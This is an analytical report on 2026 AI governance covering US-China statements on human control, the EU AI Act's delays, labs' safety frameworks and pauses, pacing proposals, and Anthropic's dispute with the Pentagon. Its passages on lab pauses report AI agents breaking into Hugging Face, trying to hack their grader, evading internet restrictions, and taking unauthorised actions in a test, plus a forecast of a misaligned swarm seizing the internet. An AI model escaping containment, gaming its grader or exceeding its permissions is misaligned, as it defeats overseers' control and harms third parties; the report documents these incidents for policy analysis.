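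In China's readout of the meeting, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout attributes this call to Xi alone, records no reply from Trump on AI, and does not mention military decisions.

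Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into how to define it.

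Bloomberg reported that on the same trip, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he conceded that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A few joint guardrails could be compatible with opposing robust regulation only if they were narrow or voluntary.

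The most specific claim came from Bessent, in a television interview after he returned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

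If the agreement covers any military decision, it would forbid a drone to choose and attack a truck by itself, but if it covers only major operations, a general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones pick their own targets. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who examines each target or one who presses a button once.

Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but Chinese commanders have no Chinese text that contains the promise, and American diplomats could not hold China to it.

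Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit.

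### Telling commitment from talk

A government's promise is a commitment only if it changes what the government will do when it would benefit from breaking its word. Any promise of human control can be put to three tests: whether keeping it requires the government to give something up, whether other countries can check that it is being kept, and whether it still binds the government when keeping it would let a rival gain. A treaty can meet the third test even if it releases a country whose rival has cheated, but not if it lets a country leave merely because its rival has built a better model.

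Checking matters because the less likely a rival is to notice cheating, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In Abraham and colleagues' first example, where accelerating alone gains a country one point, a penalty of just over one point is enough if the rival always notices. If the rival notices a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed four points, and if it never notices, no penalty is large enough.

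| Statement | Written record | Cost of keeping it | Can others check? | Does it bind if a rival gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | One shared text | Almost none | Very little to check | No limit to keep |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Both readouts | Low | No | Probably |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' releases | Embarrassment and some secrecy | Meetings, but not unreported incidents | Doubtful |
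| Xi's calls for human control, September and November 2026 | China's readout in November | None as stated | No | No |
| Trump's "joint guardrails", November 2026 | None known | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | None | High for all decisions, low for major operations | No | Bessent says yes |

The nuclear statement does best on the last question because a government has a selfish reason to keep to it. A machine that launched missiles after a false alarm would bring retaliation on its own country, whatever the rival had promised. This reason might weaken if a government feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, since an automatic launch system would then look like a way to preserve deterrence.

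Bessent argued that competition would not affect the promise about military decisions. This is plausible for a decision to start a war, which leaders would want to make themselves anyway. It is less plausible for a fight in which one side's weapons react in milliseconds and the other side's need an officer's approval. UN talks on autonomous weapons face the same problem.

By the same measure, the new chip restrictions were a more serious commitment than anything the leaders said about control that week. They cost American companies sales, officials can investigate violations, and they are meant to stay in force when China is catching up. This shows that Washington was willing to give up more to stay ahead than to get a joint safety agreement, though the two goals need not conflict if a longer lead leaves more time for safety.

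Statements that are easy to make can still be useful in a trust game, because they may change what each country expects of the other. But a government planning to race could make the same statements. A government could be more convincing if it used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident before the other side discovered it, since one that cared only about its image would probably keep quiet.

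### What China means by human control

Xi's phrase has precedents in Chinese policy. In 2021, a committee under China's science ministry issued ethical norms under which people must be able to leave an interaction with an AI system, or stop the system from operating, at any time. The norms connect this to keeping AI under human control. In October 2023, Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls for developers to make AI explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and ensure that people can review, monitor and trace it.

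Chinese documents also discuss loss of control in the severe sense. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version in 2025 put more emphasis on preventing loss of control. The framework reflects Chinese officials' worries more than Chinese companies' obligations, because it is guidance without penalties.

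China's binding rules mostly concern who controls information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical document tells developers to test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse to answer, and to make sure it refuses at least 95% of them.

These rules give developers practice in testing and correcting models, and some of that practice would help with other dangers. But whether a model will discuss a banned protest does not determine whether people can control it or shut it down. In China, companies answer to the state and the state answers to the Communist Party, so Beijing's calls for human control imply control that ultimately rests with the Party. An American official could support the off switch that Xi's phrase implies while rejecting the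 political control that comes with it in China.

The Chinese word for "controllable" can also describe technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. At a meeting of the party's leadership in April 2025, Xi asked for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. He also asked for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, using the word in this second sense. In that sense, American export controls threaten China's control of AI.

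The same meeting set out to mobilise the whole country to catch up in AI. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 targets more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing presents safety and rapid development as compatible, and its governance initiative opposes technological monopolies and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI. A slowdown that preserved the American lead would be hard to reconcile with these aims.

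China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (Asia Times, 2026). Asia Times also describes a consensus in China that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

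Open models are hard to reconcile with Xi's call for control. They give users in poorer countries more control over the technology they depend on, because no foreign company can switch it off. For the same reason, the developer cannot recall a dangerous model or correct every copy after people have downloaded it. China could require tests before open weights are released, but after that, the kind of control its 2021 norms describe depends on each person who runs a copy.

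Xi's statements may still be sincere. A government that wants to control its society has good reason to fear a machine it cannot control. A country that is behind also has little to lose by calling for restraint, since restraint might slow the leader more. The United States could find out how much China would give up for human control only by offering it a specific bargain, and neither government has published one.

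### The European Union's law and its exceptions

The EU has gone further than either power by making human oversight a legal duty. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override their outputs and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar.

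The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the act describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. The act can cover an image-recognition system sold to a police force but not the same system sold to an intelligence agency. The excluded systems do not have to meet the EU's requirement for a stop button, but national laws and the laws of war still apply to them.

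Even the civilian rules in the EU's AI Act have come under pressure over competitiveness. In 2024, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness warned that complex regulation was holding back technology companies, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. The deal moves the deadline for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

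The delay was justified partly by competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, which made compliance harder. Still, the postponed duties include the stop-button rule, the act's most direct guarantee of human control, which will now take effect 16 months later than planned.

The delay leaves the act's separate rules for general-purpose models in place. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control among them. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. These rules burden companies, outsiders can check compliance, and the obligations apply even if a Chinese or American rival moves ahead. But legislators can change the law when they worry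 about falling behind, as they have already done with the high-risk rules.

### What people in other countries want

Support for rules on AI extends well beyond the United States. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including the United States and China, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They recruited about 1,000 people in each country through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy percent said AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% thought existing laws were adequate. About three quarters wanted international laws.

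Online panels tend to miss people without good internet access, which is a bigger problem in Nigeria than in Norway. The questions also didn't mention any downsides, so the survey is better evidence of broad demand for rules than of support for a slowdown.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

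China was not one of the 25 countries surveyed, so its low score reflects only foreign opinion. Even so, the figures suggest a political problem for any agreement on human control. The United States and China most need to reach one, but people abroad trust them less to regulate AI. If only those two governments could check compliance, everyone else would have to rely on their assurances.

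## How competition shapes companies' own limits

In the United States, the most detailed limits on training and releasing frontier models are the ones developers wrote for themselves. In these safety frameworks, companies promise what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* by frontierrisk. Keeping these promises puts a company at a greater disadvantage when rivals have promised less, and some companies now explicitly allow for that.

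### Thresholds, tests and responses

A company describes a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to a response if a model has it. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

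In early August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet this threshold, and it slowed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had slowed a release over hacking risks before. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it two days later. A company can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold if it decides its safeguards are good enough.

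Applying the thresholds also takes judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of progress normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would now grow 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

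Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automation threshold and the public version of the assessment omits important information.

Competition could influence how companies set their own limits without anyone mentioning it. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. That is a sensible reason, but a company in a hurry would have wanted the same change, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

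### Clauses about competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic said the commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

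In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

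A company's recommendations for AI developers can differ greatly from its own plans. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which might or might not produce such protection.

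An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a model for safety's sake. The last row below is not one of the appendix's scenarios but follows from what they leave out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automation threshold, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
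| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near that threshold has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

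A promise would be hardest to keep in a close race with a careless competitor. In July, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Conditional promises like these make sense in a trust game, but Anthropic requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one secretive company, in China or elsewhere, could be enough to release it from its promise.

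OpenAI's April 2025 update to its framework included a more direct clause, which said the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, but the clause still lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

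Google DeepMind takes a milder position. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which models could pose severe risks. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before the company deploys a model widely. The company also acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them, which is more a reason for common rules than for relaxing its own.

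The reasoning behind these clauses applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little danger. But each poorly controlled AI system adds a separate risk of something going wrong. If each had an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, two would create an annual risk of almost 4%, and five a risk of nearly 10%. The second company's system adds about as much danger as the first's, so a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for a company to be careless too.

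Under Anthropic's policy, if the company justifies going ahead partly because others are creating similar risks, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve it. These requirements make it harder to relax safeguards quietly, but the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

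### Asking for the means to slow down

In the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", employees wrote that each company and country was under the same intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They wanted the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

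The open letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count had reached 1,224 when thezvi published *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. Most signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Besides Amodei, they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark; and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

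The statement did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted, so an employee could sign it and keep making models more capable. This helps explain how the leaders of competing companies could all sign, and it makes the number of signatures weak evidence of what any of them would give up. Still, a pause that nobody can check would be hard to sustain, so it was reasonable to ask for the tools first.

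AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international system. Domestic rules would at least address the companies' complaint that limiting themselves lets their American rivals get ahead. The rules would affect a foreign competitor only to the extent that it depends on copying American work.

### Pauses in the middle of the race

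OpenAI did slow down that summer. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

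During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

Some of the competitive disadvantage continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A rival that skipped the monitoring could therefore run about 20% more of that activity on the same chips.

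Anthropic first said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, too, had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. A company that presents itself as safer than its rivals has a commercial reason to keep quiet about such a pause, although rivals would be more willing to stop if they knew about it.

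OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

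During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that safety cases that rigorous were still an aspiration for AI.

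These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a signature, because they delayed valuable work. But they lasted only weeks, and most followed faults in a company's own systems, which it had reason to fix regardless of what its rivals did. No frontier company has made the much larger sacrifice of stopping for six months over a model that had not yet misbehaved while its rivals kept going.

### From voluntary steps to common rules

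In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is Amodei's extrapolation, but the argument for better containment doesn't depend on the exact date or cost.

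The essay also explains why Amodei did not support a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so a pause would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, which makes extra time more useful.

Amodei proposed three steps, each depending on more parties than the one before. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. This was the only step Anthropic could promise by itself, and it committed to it immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

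In November, Amodei outlined a law with five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would have ways to pace the frontier as a whole.

The proposed legal speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is currently 14 days, and it has also accepted a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. The difference between the two waits is a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic thinks is right for everyone than it will adopt alone. The voluntary wait may grow, since Amodei presents the company's measures as first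 steps towards the framework.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

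OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Companies can calculate it with little computation and compare models on the same text, but it is an indirect measure of danger. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained to run long hacking operations. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, so a rival cannot tell what it would be agreeing to.

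### Objections to pacing

Critics such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström find the steps too small. Lifland estimates that even the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, which suggests that a 14-day wait would achieve very little. Pachocki wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. If he is right, companies need far more than an extra two weeks between models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes Pachocki, also reports a critic's charge that OpenAI lobbies against mandatory audits.

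Amodei, who opposes a full stop, replies that careful development can make the risks very small. The November essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This assurance is weaker than the one Anthropic removed in February, because it depends on the company's beliefs about AI in general rather than on whether a particular model has adequate safeguards.

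Other critics think the companies are asking for rules that protect them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Critics have grounds for suspicion. On 4 June, Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A pause that preserved Anthropic's place among the market leaders could have helped its investors.

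The Internet Governance Project (2026) was also sceptical of the June proposal. It found the growing links between frontier developers, geopolitical rivalry and US security agencies potentially troublesome. Two days before the proposal, the government had issued an order setting up a classified process to decide which models count as frontier. If officials and a few large companies settle the criteria in secret, smaller competitors will struggle to tell whether they concern safety or market position.

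Pacing rules could protect incumbents or help their rivals, depending on how the rules are designed. A small company would find audits and resident evaluators harder to afford than Anthropic would, though Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. If the speed limit made every company wait before using each stronger model, the leaders would keep their places, but if it applied only to models at the frontier, the followers could catch up while the leaders waited.

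The companies' motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. According to Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on competitors that train their models on others' outputs. This would clearly help the companies being copied. Outside evaluators free to publish embarrassing findings would help them much less. Amodei says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture, and that it has at times given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Legislators can judge each proposal by whom it would burden, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

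Trump and others object that a slowdown would help China. Amodei answers that coordinated pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is plausible for commercial advantage, since American rivals would all wait together. With a national lead measured in months, the objection about China is weak against the 60-to-90-day rule but much stronger against the many-year slowdown Lifland thinks necessary.

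### What one company can do alone

A company acting alone can take many precautions that delay it by only a few weeks. It can isolate its test systems, monitor its models, give outside evaluators access and postpone a release. OpenAI did several of these things in 2026 and still released Astra in September. Customers probably don't notice a two-week pause in training, but they would notice if a competitor's product were clearly better for half a year.

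Investors make a longer pause harder. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, prices that make sense only if investors expect very fast growth. Anthropic's trust gives it some protection from investor pressure. But a company that stopped earning enough to pay for computing power would fall behind the leading developers, even if every shareholder supported the pause.

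Staff can also push companies toward safer practices. Amodei describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This drives what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which companies compete for talent and customers partly on safety. It could spread practices that burden companies far less than losing good researchers would, but it is less likely to produce a long pause, since many researchers also want to work on the most capable models.

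Employees can also check whether a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic lets them report violations anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But in July 2026, it narrowed access to its fully unredacted risk reports from all regularly cleared staff to at least 200 people because of how sensitive some of the information was. The change may well improve security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

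A long pause would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals agreed to pause too, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to hold back their best models for three months, a court might treat the arrangement as a cartel even if its purpose was safety. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

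*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and pause related work too, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the simplest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure holds it to the scheme. This involves less legal risk than a binding agreement between rivals, but any company can still choose not to pause.

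A law that imposed the same wait on every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. They also could no longer use a careless American rival as an excuse to weaken their own safeguards. Until such a law exists, companies can announce what they would do if others joined them, as Anthropic does in its appendix, but none can make the others join.

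## When a supplier limits military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also limit how buyers use its AI system by prohibiting certain uses in the contract, as Anthropic did with the US military. In early 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security.

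### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes in detail what followed. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the military's version of Claude were looser than those for the commercial version. They allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

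Anthropic defended the two limits differently. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That argument weakens as models become more reliable. Anthropic's argument about surveillance, which gets stronger as models become more capable, was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold billions of separate records of where people went and what they bought, but lack the staff to combine them. A capable model could turn those records into a profile of every person in a city.

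### From negotiation to designation

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

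The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who would guarantee the limits. A contract would have bound the Pentagon even if its leaders changed their minds or its lawyers reinterpreted the law, which is why Anthropic valued it and Hegseth objected to it.

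Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. That requirement would give Anthropic an effective veto when a commander had only minutes to respond to an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions in any way beyond the usage limits.

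On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar it from military contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while the second implies that the military needs it.

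Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Hours later, according to Duffy in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

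Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, as Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. They never signed a deal, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because the 2018 law sends such cases straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

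| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |

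Lin held that the 2010 law was aimed at covert sabotage, so openly insisting on contract terms could not make a company an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's four-page memo, the government's only written risk analysis, partly blamed the growing risk on Anthropic's hostility in the press. Lin's ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in law. But she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so it could still use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

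The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and was not punishing the company for supporting AI regulation.

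The Pentagon can obey both rulings. Under the appeals court's decision, it can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Under Lin's ruling, it can't bar an aircraft manufacturer that sells to the military from using Claude to design a passenger jet. Lin's ruling also means that civilian agencies no longer have to follow Trump's ban.

The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because they disagree about both the government's motive and fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, while the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. The different statutes explain only part of this disagreement. The 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice in an emergency, but both courts also applied the same Constitution.

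Lin's view of the motive is better supported, since Hegseth and Trump explained their decisions in public. The majority is right that Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon an independent reason to stop relying on Claude, but that reason supports ending a contract more clearly than it supports calling the supplier a security risk. Both laws permit excluding a supplier only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that officials had considered any before making the designation in her case.

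The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the 2018 law's definition of a risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

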